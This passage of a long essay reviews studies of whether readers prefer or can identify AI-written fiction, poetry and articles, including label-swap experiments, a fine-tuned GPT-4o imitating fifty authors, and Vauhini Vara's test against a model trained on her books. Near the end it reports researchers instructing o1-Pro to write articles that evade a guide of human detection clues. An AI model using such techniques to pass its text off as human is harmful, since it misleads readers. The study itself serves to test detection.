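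One exercise is a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case e, so anyone can check whether a version follows the rule. Wright's translation has no e's, while GPT-4's version has nine. With correct labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version, and with swapped labels, 6 of 33 did. These groups are too small to show whether the labels mattered, but most people in both preferred the version that followed the rule. The models chose GPT-4's version in 29% of runs when it was labeled correctly and in 64% when it was labeled as human work. One model wrongly praised it for leaving out the letter e.

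The models also explained their choices, and the explanations changed with the labels. For the science-fiction exercise, Queneau added a Martian and invented words such as "vrxtz", whereas GPT-4 turned the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a space jacket. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, praised the invented words under Queneau's name and called the same words excessive when the label credited them to an AI. In a larger comparison, where fourteen models judged one another's versions against Queneau's, swapping the labels changed the chosen text in about a third of 5,846 cases. The science-fiction pair also shows a limit of the design, which fixes the anecdote but still leaves some choices about content, such as whether to include a Martian. People who judged that pair without labels split fifteen to fifteen.

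Psychologists Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg at Villanova University found a similar effect with short stories that didn't imitate any particular author. In the first experiment of *Bot or not*, each participant read one story, written by either a person or ChatGPT. Half were told that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who actually wrote it. The preprint reports 1,498 participants, and Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) gives 1,682 for the published version. Participants rated the AI story higher in quality and found it more absorbing. They also rated a story higher on both counts if they believed a person had written it, so they liked the AI story best when it was labelled as human.

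Only the second and third experiments tested recognition. Their 905 participants read both kinds of story and guessed where each came from, and they did no better than chance. According to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, only four in ten could correctly identify the chatbot's stories. The two results are compatible if readers leaned toward answering "human". A reader who cannot tell the difference but answers "human" 60% of the time will be right about 60% of the human stories, 40% of the AI stories and half overall.

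Other researchers have found the same bias against the AI label. When Chu and Liu swapped the labels on human and ChatGPT stories, readers disliked the stories they thought were written by AI, according to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*. Berg, Raj and Seamans also found that people judge creative writing less favorably when they know it is AI-made, but the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* notes that the researchers leave open whether this will last as such writing becomes common.

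Köbis and Mossink are the exception. Their readers chose the human poem about 6.5 times out of ten, whether or not they were told which poem was human. Even the readers without labels knew that each pair contained one poem by an algorithm, so they may have guessed which it was and marked it down. Haverals and Martin avoided this problem by not mentioning AI to their unlabelled group. GPT-2's poems may also have been so weak that readers would have preferred the human poems whatever the labels.

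### Liking a text and recognising its author

In a 2026 quiz, the *New York Times* asked readers to choose the passage they liked better, but not to identify which one was written by AI. A vote for the AI passage therefore doesn't show whether the reader thought a human wrote it.

The answers to the two questions also affect each other. Readers who can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote a poem, but assume that people write better poetry, will guess that the poem they prefer is the human one. If they prefer simple poems and the AI poems are simpler, they will be wrong more often than right. This could explain Porter and Machery's below-chance score even if participants had no separate sense of what machine writing is like. And when readers know that one of two texts is by an AI, as in Köbis and Mossink's experiment, their guess about which one it is can influence which text they prefer.

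Untrained readers disagreed with critics long before computers wrote verse. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the Cambridge critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the authors' names. Some students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, and a sonnet by John Donne was received coldly. These reactions don't show that Noyes had learned to imitate Donne. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) examined five collections of ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 critics, students and lay readers. They argue that studies of AI fiction contradict one another largely because different readers value different things. Studies that report preferences therefore need to describe their readers. For example, "people prefer AI poetry" is too broad a summary of a sample in which, by Davis's account, 90% read poetry a few times a year or less.

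### What readers who do not know the author can reveal

Two thirds of Porter and Machery's participants said they were "not familiar at all" with the poet whose work they were judging. None of the 301 students in the Lovecraft survey had read him, because the researchers discarded the answers of the four who had as too few to analyse. A natural objection is that such readers can't judge how good an imitation is, since they have little or nothing to compare it with.

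The Dennett quiz supports the objection, because every group chose from the same answers, and the groups that knew his work did far better than the Prolific participants. Köbis and Mossink also found that readers who could name the poets did better, but some of those readers may have remembered the poem rather than judged its style.

Other results suggest that experience doesn't always help. Porter and Machery found no measurable advantage for participants with more experience of poetry, though the sample included few such readers, and the poems that quoted Chaucer, Dickinson and Byron put them at a disadvantage. In *Bot or not*, self-described fiction experts did no better than other participants. Farrell (2026), in *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, gave 69 professional translators three Italian stories, two by ChatGPT-4o and one by a person. About 16% correctly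 separated the AI stories from the human one, and nearly as many took the AI stories for human and the human story for AI. Both groups presumably noticed a difference, but the second group misinterpreted it.

However, none of those three groups was expert in a particular author. Knowing a lot of fiction helps readers tell whether a person wrote a text only if they also know how machines write, and helps them tell whether Lovecraft wrote it only if they have read Lovecraft. Readers who know neither machine writing nor the author's work must rely on general ideas of what a person or a machine would write, and Porter and Machery's participants had wrong ideas about both.

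The objection therefore weakens some results more than others. Readers who don't know an author can still catch an imitation by faults that are visible without any comparison, as they often did with GPT-2, and an imitation caught this way has failed a low standard. If they miss it, the result shows that it passes as plausible verse or horror prose but doesn't test its likeness to Whitman or Lovecraft. Davis's rule shows that an imitation can pass with very little such likeness, since the poems that fooled most readers had almost nothing of their supposed authors' styles. Garrido-Merchán and colleagues planned a more demanding test, in which Lovecraft scholars would read a revised version of their story.

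Knowing AI writing may help readers more than knowing the author. In *Bot or not*, participants who reported expertise with AI did better than the others. Readers with long experience of AI text do better still. Davis expects that Porter and Machery's participants would have scored very high if they had first seen five labelled AI poems and five labelled human poems. He doubts that the experiment is worth running, because the differences are so obvious once someone has pointed them out.

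## Fifty authors imitated by trained writers and by AI models

Two thirds of the participants in Porter and Machery's poetry experiment did not know the poet they were judging. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by showing readers a real passage and asking which of two imitations, one by a person and one by a model, was closer to it in style. The human imitators were trained writers, most of whom had published fiction in literary magazines. In the March 2026 version of the study, which has many more readers than the first, readers with training in creative writing preferred the human imitations to those of prompted models, but preferred a fine-tuned model's imitations to the human ones.

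### Writers, models and readers

The researchers worked with five doctoral students of English literature to pick 50 authors, including Ernest Hemingway, Virginia Woolf, Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, which award the highest US degree in creative writing. Three writers imitated each author, for a total of 150 passages. The writers chose whom to imitate, had no deadline and earned $75 per passage.

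The models in the prompting condition were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, leading models of 2024 that newer ones have since replaced. They received the same instructions as the writers, including a detailed description of a real passage's content. For Ottessa Moshfegh, the passage came from *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*. In it, the narrator recalls a phone call with her friend Reva, buys a video recorder on September 11, 2001, and keeps replaying footage of a woman leaping from the North Tower. Every imitator had to cover these events in about 250 words. Each model wrote one passage per author, and the researchers paired each of these 150 passages with a human-written one.

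For the fine-tuning condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage it would later imitate. Each copy wrote one passage, which they compared with all three human passages for that author, making 90 pairs.

The 28 writers also served as the trained readers, though never of their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from Prolific. On each question, three trained readers and about twenty general readers judged every pair without knowing who had written what, and gave reasons for their choices. The trained readers made 1,440 of the 10,920 judgments.

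### The reversal, and how to read the odds ratios

| Readers and question | Prompted models: odds ratio | AI chosen | Fine-tuned GPT-4o: odds ratio | AI chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, stylistic fidelity | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Trained, writing quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General, stylistic fidelity | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| General, writing quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

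The percentages for prompted models are averages over the three models. An odds ratio above 1 favours the AI and one below 1 favours the human writers, but its size is easy to misread. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds of their choosing it are p/(1 − p), and the odds of their choosing the human passage are (1 − p)/p. The odds ratio divides the first by the second:

OR = [p/(1 − p)]²

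The square arises because each judgment enters the analysis twice, as a win for one passage and a loss for the other. The square root of 8.16 is 2.86, so trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's passage almost three times for every time they chose the human one. That is a win rate of 74% in the style comparisons (2.86/3.86).

The Decoder's *AI models can mimic famous authors' writing styles using just two books* reported instead that experts chose the AI passages "eight times more often". Chakrabarty and colleagues make this mistake easy by describing the ratios of 0.16 and 0.13 as six- to eightfold preferences for human writing. Trained readers actually chose the human passages about two and a half times as often as the prompted models' passages.

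Trained readers favored the fine-tuned model more strongly on style than on quality. The 95% confidence interval for its win rate is 68% to 79% on style and 52% to 64% on quality, so its advantage on quality could be very small.

The prompted models performed very differently. Trained readers chose Claude's passage in 43% of quality comparisons, with a confidence interval that includes 50%, while GPT-4o and Gemini each won only 19%. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so the fairest comparison is between its prompted and fine-tuned versions. With fine-tuning, its win rate among trained readers rose from 32% to 74% on style and from 19% to 58% on quality. The fine-tuned versions covered only 30 of the 50 authors, who might have been easier to imitate, but the win rate also rose when the same authors were compared. Among all readers, fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate for the median author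 by 34 percentage points on style and 13 on quality.

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), reports higher figures for the same trained readers because it counts only the majority choice among the three readers of each pair. Majorities preferred the quality of the human passage in 83% of pairs with prompted models, and that of the AI passage in 62% of pairs with the fine-tuned model. These figures do not contradict the 73% and 58% of single judgments in the table, since majority voting magnifies a preference that individual readers share.

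### How far readers agreed

The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when readers agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. When readers judged the style of prompted passages, kappa was 0.58 among trained readers and 0.10 among general readers. This means that two trained readers comparing the same pair of passages made the same choice about four times in five, while two general readers did so little more than half the time.

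Trained readers agreed even more about the quality of the fine-tuned model's passages, with a kappa of 0.67, although they preferred those passages in only 58% of their judgments. If each reader had been nearly undecided about every pair, they would often have disagreed with one another. They must have found the model's passage clearly better in some pairs and clearly worse in others. The 58% is an average, so a model could reach it while failing badly on some passages.

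General readers agreed little with one another on quality in either condition, at 0.08 and 0.12. Their written reasons suggest why trained readers disagreed with them about the prompted models. General readers praised writing that "flows well" or was easy to follow. One complained of unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, quoted particular lines and cared more about the narrator's point of view. When the fine-tuned model imitated Tony Tulathimutte, a novelist who writes about people who live online, a trained reader admired the passage's idiosyncratic voice, while a general reader had to read it twice and preferred the plainer human version.

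### What fine-tuning changed

The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted models' passages, 3% of the fine-tuned models' passages (one of 30) and none of the human ones. A second detector, GPTZero, flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Anand and colleagues found a similar gap between post-trained models and their base models, so the detectors are probably responding mostly to the assistant's style, which fine-tuning on a novelist's work removes. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that accuse books of being machine-made, concludes from these figures that commercial AI books may be more like the fine-tuned passages than the prompted ones. If so, a detector's failure to flag a book is weak evidence that a suspicious reviewer was wrong.

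Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that readers changed their preference because fine-tuning removed such quirks, above all clichés. They had Claude 4.1 Opus list the clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers independently removed the phrases they didn't consider clichés. Cliché density is the percentage of a passage's words that belong to the phrases both researchers kept. They then ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two quantities is explained by a third. In the prompting condition, trained readers chose passages with higher Pangram scores less often, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of that link. After fine-tuning it accounted for 1.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

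This only weakly supports the explanation. Even in the prompting condition, clichés explained less than a fifth of the link between detector score and preference, and adding two further features of style raised the explained share to only 25.4%. Pangram also gives nearly every human passage a score close to 0 and nearly every prompted one a score close to 1, so the score is little more than a label for who wrote the passage, and its link with preference mostly reflects trained readers' preference for the human passages. After fine-tuning, almost all scores are close to 0, which leaves hardly any differences for clichés to explain, so their share could have fallen to about 1% no matter what changed the readers' preferences.

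A Junot Díaz story opens with a man whose fiancée discovers that he has cheated on her with fifty women. In Gemini's version, the couple walk on a beach with "the sand stretching out like a metaphor for the distance between you", and the passage later mentions a "suffocating blanket of remorse". All three trained readers preferred a human imitation, and one objected that Gemini's version spelled out exactly what conclusions to draw. The fine-tuned model's version used Díaz's mixture of Spanish and slang and ended with the man hearing his fiancée cry in the bathroom. All three readers preferred it to the same human imitation, and one praised it for leaving the couple's questions unspoken.

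That difference is partly in content. Both models worked from the same outline, but Gemini added explanations of the man's feelings. The fine-tuned model mostly didn't, but it added details such as a poisoned liver and the *fukú*, the curse that runs through Díaz's novel *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao*. So the fine-tuned model had learned something about what Díaz tends to mention and leave out, as well as how he phrases it.

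The model had also learned some of his sentences. The remark that the curse sometimes "works patiently" follows the opening pages of that novel almost word for word. Chakrabarty and colleagues checked for copying by comparing every passage with the original it imitated. They found little overlap, and generated a new passage whenever the model had repeated the original's phrases. They also compared the passages with the author's complete works and report that the models repeated little of that text verbatim, though that result is consistent with an occasional copied sentence like this one. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows that fine-tuning of this kind can make a model reproduce long stretches of books it memorised in pretraining, so some of the fidelity may be recall.

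### More text by the author made no visible difference

The training sets ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for the Turkish novelist Orhan Pamuk. Their size did not predict how often the model won. On style, the estimated gain was 0.9 percentage points per additional million tokens, but the interval runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 3.7, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The researchers trained the models of four prolific authors, including Haruki Murakami and Margaret Atwood, on one pass through the books and the other models on three, which made the amounts of training less unequal than the amounts of text.

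Tulathimutte is the main exception. The AI won only 18% of the style judgments for him, against 76% for Murakami, although The Decoder wrote that the model had imitated the two equally well. It won 56% of the quality judgments for Tulathimutte. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), co-author Paramveer Dhillon gives two reasons: the model had few tokens to learn from, and Tulathimutte's transgressive humour, internet slang and abrupt changes of tone are hard to reproduce. The first reason fits poorly with the finding that corpus size had no overall link to success. Chance could also have played a part, because all 72 judgments concern the only passage his model wrote.

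The same limit applies to every author. Adding readers gives a more precise estimate of how people rate these 30 AI passages, but doesn't show how the same models would do with another 30. The statistical analysis accounts for one reader judging many pairs, but not for many readers judging the same passage, so its intervals are probably too narrow as predictions about new passages. The direction of the style result is still hard to doubt, since the AI won a majority of the judgments for 29 of the 30 authors.

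Fine-tuning gave the model far more of the author's writing, on average 583 times as many tokens as the prompt contained, and also trained it out of the assistant's habits. If the amount of the author's writing were what mattered, the models with the largest training sets should have done best. They didn't, which is weak evidence that much of the benefit came from losing the assistant's style, although even the smallest training set was much larger than any prompt. Training a model on one novelist and then prompting it to imitate another would help separate the two effects, but the experiment didn't include this test.

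Either way, the prompted GPT-4o lost because of how the researchers had used it, not because a model could learn no more from the author's books by imitation.

### A contest between imitators

The fine-tuned model beat other imitators of authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, but it was not compared with the authors' own writing. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say they excluded the original passages because readers could have found them online or remembered them, and would then have favored them. Using an author's unpublished work avoids this problem, and the novelist Vauhini Vara supplied one of hers for her own test.

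The better the human imitators were, the more impressive the model's victory is. Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that MFA writers may not be especially good at mimicry, which is a different skill from writing well in their own voice. One of the writers later described the task as paid work done under time constraints, although there was no deadline. The writers also received only twenty excerpts, as the prompted models did, while each fine-tuned model had trained on nearly everything its author had published. Some writers presumably knew their chosen author's books well, but they didn't have to. Someone who had just read the author's complete works would be a closer human counterpart to the fine-tuned model.

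The researchers also edited the fine-tuned passages. They regenerated any that left out required content, then had an ordinary GPT-4o correct grammar, typing errors, awkward constructions and logical inconsistencies. They describe no similar correction of the human passages, and a published human imitation of Marilynne Robinson still has "status" where the writer evidently meant "statue". Such small slips could have lost the writers some votes on quality, but they are less likely to explain the larger difference on style.

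The imitators also worked from an outline that the researchers had taken from the real passage. When GPT-4o produced outlines during training, the researchers instructed it to keep the sentences in order. An imitator therefore knew who was in the scene, what happened and roughly in what order. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that writing literary prose from an outline still demands many decisions about words, syntax and narrative framing, and the Díaz passages support this. But the original author had already made the larger decisions, such as inventing a grieving woman who replays the footage of a stranger's fall and finds it beautiful.

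The passages were also no longer than 450 words. Dhillon is fairly confident that a fine-tuned model could keep up an author's voice for longer, because voice shows up quickly. Dhillon thinks plot, pacing and consistency over a whole book are a harder problem, which the team is now studying. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) also describes long fiction as difficult, even though its authors had reproduced the craft of writers as distinctive as Faulkner and Borges by fine-tuning much older models. They are now studying complete AI novels and find that the same model produces markedly different fiction depending on how people prompt it and organise the work.

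Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the *New York Times* quiz as independent support because 54% of its more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. That is close to the result in their own study, where general readers favored prompted models in 57% of quality judgments. But the quiz measured only preference, so it can't corroborate the finding about fidelity. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), however, readers who spent about four hours on each book often preferred the human translation and complained about the AI's phrasing and voice. Translation is a different task, but this result is a reason to be cautious about extending preferences for short excerpts to whole books.

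### Writers who had chosen the AI

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages with the judges' verdicts. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred an AI passage to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. The AI passage had therefore won in every pair the writers saw, including some with passages by prompted models, which had usually lost. The writers might have reacted less strongly if they had seen all the results.

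Many of the writers were shaken. One was "pretty horrified", having expected to be better at telling AI writing apart. Another had not thought a machine capable of irony. A third had felt confident about an imitation of the essayist and novelist Roxane Gay and now doubted their own grasp of language. The fine-tuned model did best on style when imitating Gay, winning 71 of 72 judgments. These accounts show that AI passages had pleased readers who did not expect them to. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody asked the writers during the judging which passages came from a model.

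Some questioned their own standards. One worried that looking mainly for readability had led them to pass over the more unusual passage. Others attributed the result to the model's access to vast amounts of text, or pointed out that its first drafts are already polished, while a person has to revise. One compared AI's homogenising voice to the effect of MFA programmes. If the programmes do have that effect, it might also help explain why their own students did worse than the AI as imitators.

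Several writers responded that the value of writing lies in its process and intention. One called writing "a way of seeing or a way of thinking" and said that handing it to AI removes what the writer gets from doing it. Another said literature's chief qualities are emotional catharsis and new ways of understanding the world, and a third said that creative work needs an insight that produces something completely new. The contest had not tested the writers on these things, because the subject of each passage, and any insight behind it, came from the novelist whom both the writer and the model were imitating. That the writers responded after learning they had lost is therefore not a reason to dismiss their views as consolation.

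## Vauhini Vara's unpublished novel against a model trained on her books

The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara could enter her own writing in such a contest without readers recognising it, because she was working on a novel that nobody else had read. She talked Tuhin Chakrabarty into letting her compete with a model trained on her work, and described the result in December 2025 in a *New Yorker* essay, *What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?*

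Vara had called ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat", a line Chakrabarty and colleagues quote in their paper. By the time of the test, she thought this described the products companies sell, not AI writing in general. According to Vox's *Could you spot an AI-written book?* (2026), she believed that writers and readers wrongly expect all AI prose to sound alike, and she wanted to see whether the people who knew her work best could pick out the AI prose.

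### Four passages and seven readers

Chakrabarty fine-tuned the model on Vara's three published books and some of her journalism. Vara supplied four excerpts from the new novel, a language model summarised them, and the fine-tuned model wrote passages from the summaries. Seven people who knew her work then read two passages by her and two by the model. They knew that half were hers and had to say which. In Today, Explained's *Is it a bad book or is it AI?* (2026), Vara says the readers included her best friend since the age of 13 and writers she had known since she was 19 or 20.

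None of the seven identified more than half of the passages correctly. The novelist Karan Mahajan, who has read Vara's work for about twenty years, got all four wrong. In Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, Vara recalls that a mutual friend had expected him to do much better than the rest because he is a writer and teaches at Brown University.

On the podcast, Vara read aloud one passage by the model and one of her own. In the model's passage, about 80 words long, a startup founder called Gaia tells the narrator, a journalist, that mentoring other founders has meant more to her than running her own company. It ends with a small joke about counting fulfilment as a return on investment. The host, Noel King, liked that it ended by making a point. In Vara's passage, about 110 words long, the narrator remembers her mother reading her private journal when the narrator was in ninth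 grade, and takes comfort in thinking that her mother could not have understood most of it.

Many people thought AI had written the journal passage. Its first sentence says that we write "no matter whether anyone will read them", where "them" refers to nothing, and Vara thinks this mistake was the best sign that she had written it. She may be right if Chakrabarty had GPT-4o correct the model's grammar, as in the fifty-author experiment, because a mistake would then suggest a human writer. King noticed the mistake, but only after learning that the passage was Vara's and asking to hear the opening again.

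### What the scores can prove

There are six ways to choose two passages out of four. One of them gets everything right and one gets everything wrong. The other four pick one of Vara's passages and one of the model's, which makes two of the four answers correct. Someone who guesses therefore scores 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6, and nobody can score 1 or 3. "No more than half" means only that nobody had a perfect score. For seven people guessing independently, the probability of that is

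(5/6)⁷ ≈ 0.28

So seven guessers would produce Vara's result more than a quarter of the time. Mahajan's score isn't surprising either, since 72% of the time at least one of the seven would get everything wrong.

Skilled readers would rarely have done so badly. If each had an even chance of a perfect score, all seven would miss it with a probability of (1/2)⁷, or under 1%. The bell-curve model used for the Dennett quiz can translate this into a level of skill. A reader gets a perfect score if both of Vara's passages sound more like her than either of the model's, and the probability of that is

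P(perfect) = ∫ 2φ(x) Φ(x) Φ(d′ − x)² dx

Here x is a score for how strongly the more convincing of the two imitations resembles Vara's writing, 2φ(x)Φ(x) is the probability density of x, and Φ(d′ − x) is the chance that one genuine passage scores higher than x.

| Reader's skill (share correct with two texts) | Chance of a perfect score | Chance that none of seven has one |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, guessing | 17% | 28% |
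| 60% | 26% | 12% |
| 77%, as estimated for Dennett's experts | 48% | 1% |

Even if the true figure for Dennett's experts was 71%, the last entry would be only 3%. Vara's readers were therefore very probably worse at identifying her writing among these passages than the experts were at identifying Dennett's. We can't tell whether her readers had a little skill or none, because the result is only about twice as likely if they were guessing as if they would be right 60% of the time. Seven scores can't support Vara's claim on the podcast that none of them could tell the difference.

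One newsletter writer who did not know Vara reports in Last Week's New Yorker Review's *The Weekend Special* (2025) that he or she got all four passages right and thought it very obvious which were human. One guesser in six would also get all four right, and readers who failed had less reason to announce it. The newsletter also gives the number of Vara's readers as nine. If that were correct, nine guessers would have produced the result 19% of the time, which changes little.

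A bigger weakness is that the readers all judged the same four passages. The calculation treats their mistakes as independent, but one misleading passage is enough to prevent everyone from getting a perfect score. Vara also chose passages that she expected to be tricky, including a couple that she thought could pass for AI. The passages were short, and Vox points out that short fragments have less room for the patterns that reveal AI writing. Readers might have easily recognized her writing in four other passages or in a whole chapter.

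A larger test in 2026 shows how much the choice of text can matter. In *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the political commentator Richard Hanania describes writing two short opinion pieces and having Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT write their own versions from his instructions. He then asked people on X and Substack which of the three versions of each piece was his, so guessing would give 33%. On a piece about a Senate candidate, Graham Platner, 67% of 613 people chose correctly. On one about housing policy, 47% of 592 did, and 38% chose Claude's version. Among those who didn't pick ChatGPT's version, 79% chose his text over Claude's on the first subject and only 55% on the second. The author and models were the same and the audience was similar, so most of the gap probably comes from the texts.

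Unlike Dennett's readers, Hanania's regular readers did only about as well as people who seldom read him. Knowing Vara for a long time may therefore have helped her friends less than the mutual friend assumed. However, Hanania only prompted his models, while Vara's was trained on her books. Pangram correctly identified all six of Hanania's texts, but it had missed nearly all of Chakrabarty's fine-tuned passages.

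### A draft against an imitation of finished books

Vara's real passages were unrevised drafts. The model was trained on her published books, which she and her editors had presumably revised many times, so readers were comparing her rough drafts with imitations of her finished prose. She is still revising the novel, and says that people mistaking it for AI will make her more critical of it. She thinks that when people say a text sounds like AI, they mostly mean that it sounds unoriginal or clichéd.

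The unpublished novel suited the experiment because the model could not have memorised it. The model could at most reuse phrases from Vara's earlier work.

The readers' task was also harder because the novel was new, and they knew Vara from the books on which the model had trained. If the novel departs from those books, a good imitation of her earlier style could easily seem more like her than her new writing does, as happened with Dennett's answer about robots. Vara tries to do something new with every project. The novelist Whitney Terrell, who co-hosts the podcast behind the Literary Hub conversation, imitated Cormac McCarthy's sentences in his first novel and wrote much more simply in his second. He doesn't know how a model would merge the two styles. Readers also make allowances for such changes. Mahajan said that if a book by Vara had less of her style than usual, he could attribute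 it to the plainer style many authors adopt late in life.

Vara reasoned that if a model trained on her old books could predict the style of the new one, the new one was less different than she had believed. Her readers' mistakes are poor evidence for this, since they had never seen the novel and could only judge whether a passage sounded like the Vara they knew. Her own opinion is better evidence, because she was the only person who knew the new book, and she thought the imitations came close.

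### What the imitated authors thought

Other authors in the fifty-author experiment were less impressed by their imitations. In Vara's essay, Junot Díaz objects that the model's slang was wrong for its place and time, and Sigrid Nunez says that the copy lacked her sensibility. The writing students who preferred the AI had compared it only with imitations by other students, although Literary Hub's introduction says they preferred it to writers like Díaz and Nunez themselves. The students' preference therefore doesn't conflict with the two authors' criticisms.

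Both authors knew which text was the machine's, and that alone can change how people judge a text, as it did when Haverals and Martin swapped the labels on Queneau's exercises. A novelist whose books were used without permission to train the machine also has more reason than most to dislike its writing.

Díaz's objection is still easy to take seriously, because anyone who remembers how people talked in that neighbourhood in those years could check it. The trained readers who preferred the model's Díaz passage may not have known the slang well enough to notice a mistake. A likely explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model which slang appears in Díaz's books, but less reliably which words belong to which neighbourhood and decade.

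Hanania noticed similar things in Claude's versions of his essays. One used the word "unhinged", which he says he never would. In another, Claude mocked people who compare everything to El Salvador but can't name three of its cabinet ministers, and Hanania admits that he can't name one. Of the 32 readers who mentioned El Salvador or its president, Nayib Bukele, when explaining their choice, 22 had picked the wrong text. Several evidently thought the reference was typical of him, so the flaw he noticed didn't help them identify the imitation.

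Nunez's complaint is much harder to assess. She knows better than any reader what she would bother to notice in a scene and what she would leave alone, so she may well have seen a real difference. But a missing sensibility is also what someone would report if they knew a machine had written the page. Testing this would require showing her imitations mixed with pages of her own that she no longer remembers.

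Something similar happened by accident to Terrell's co-host, the novelist V. V. Ganeshananthan. A professor who teaches her novel *Brotherless Night* sent her some student papers, one of which attributed a sentence to the book. It sounded like her, but she couldn't remember writing it, and when she searched the novel it wasn't there. A single invented sentence can fool an author much more easily than a passage can, though Ganeshananthan at least did not know beforehand whether the sentence was hers. Vara also could not always find her own voice in the samples. On the podcast, five months after the essay, she said she could no longer remember which of the two passages was hers.

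### The content came from Vara

Vara herself points out that the model did not have to invent its subject matter, because it had been trained on her earlier work and then given a description of the new passages. Gaia and the conversation about mentoring may have come straight from her draft, and she doesn't say on the podcast whether the joke about return on investment was in the summary or the model added it. Her readers failed to detect a machine's wording of scenes that she had invented.

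Hanania concedes the same about his essays, since he told the models what to argue and which comparisons to make. But the sentence he thought most likely to give him away was an aside that wasn't in his instructions. After listing some insensitive remarks that Platner had made about women who allege sexual assault, he added that such statements generally don't bother him. This aside was a choice about what to say, absent from both models' versions, and at least one reader identified him partly by it.

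How much such a summary reveals about an author depends on how style is defined. Vara doubts that style can be separated from plot, character or theme, because a writer's choice of language depends on who is narrating and whom the narrator imagines as the listener. If she is right, the summaries conveyed some of her style along with her content. For example, a journalist talking to a startup founder about what made their careers worthwhile already suggests a certain tone. Mahajan separates style from content more readily. He imagined one book in Vara's voice with a weak plot and another with less of her voice but far more compelling events, and said he might choose the second.

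## Readers who do detect AI writing: frequent users and frontier models

Vara chose her seven readers because they knew her work. Knowing how machines write can help just as much. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) found five people who could tell AI articles from human ones about nine times in ten, without training or feedback on their mistakes.

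### Five readers and 300 articles

The researchers took 150 non-fiction articles, mostly under 1,000 words, from eight American publications. For each one, a model wrote a counterpart of similar length from the title and subtitle. Readers judged the articles in five batches of 60, half of them human-written. They did not see the titles, because matching titles would have revealed the pairs. For each article, they chose "human" or "AI", rated their confidence, highlighted clues and wrote a paragraph explaining their choice.

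GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four readers who did not use AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they did barely better than chance. They still rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5. Five readers who often used AI to write or edit flagged 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones. Both groups read the same 60 articles, so the inexperienced readers missed or misread the differences that the experienced readers used.

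Frequent use did not guarantee this skill. One of the five readers had stood out in a pilot. To find the rest, Russell and colleagues recruited ten professional writers and editors who often used AI, and tested them on five articles that most of the pilot readers had misjudged. Five passed, and four of those judged at least 90% of the first batch correctly. The other six dropped out of the study. Selection therefore partly explains the first-batch scores, and the four later batches, which used new articles, are a fairer test.

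| Who wrote the AI articles | AI articles caught, average reader | Human articles wrongly flagged, average reader | Errors by majority vote, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 0 |
| o1-Pro | 79% | 3% | 1 |
| o1-Pro, told to avoid the readers' clues | 74% | 7% | 0 |

Across the later batches, the average reader was correct about 90% of the time. On the scale used for the Dennett quiz, that corresponds to roughly 97% with two texts side by side, compared with an estimated 77% for Dennett's experts. But the tasks were very different, because these readers judged whole articles by assistants with a recognisable style, while Dennett's experts judged single paragraphs by a model without one.

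The majority vote of the five readers was wrong on one of the 300 articles, which o1-Pro had written and most of them took for human. A majority vote can be more accurate than the individual readers. If five readers are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority will be wrong on fewer than one article in a hundred. The vote flagged none of the 150 human articles as AI-written, but with a sample that small, the true false positive rate could be as high as 2%.

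The falling averages in the last two rows come almost entirely from one reader. During the experiments, OpenAI released o1-Pro, a model that reasons at length before answering. It used more contractions and slang than the earlier models, and this reader took informality as a sign of a human writer. The reader caught 5 of the 30 o1-Pro articles, and then none in the last batch. The other four caught 95% on average, and 92.5% in the last batch.

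For that last batch, the researchers paid the readers to write down the clues they used, compiled these into a guide, and gave it to o1-Pro with instructions to write an article that would evade detection by it. The readers became less confident, but their majority vote was still right on all 60 articles. Having the guide was evidently not enough for o1-Pro to avoid every habit that gives a text away.

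### What the experienced readers noticed

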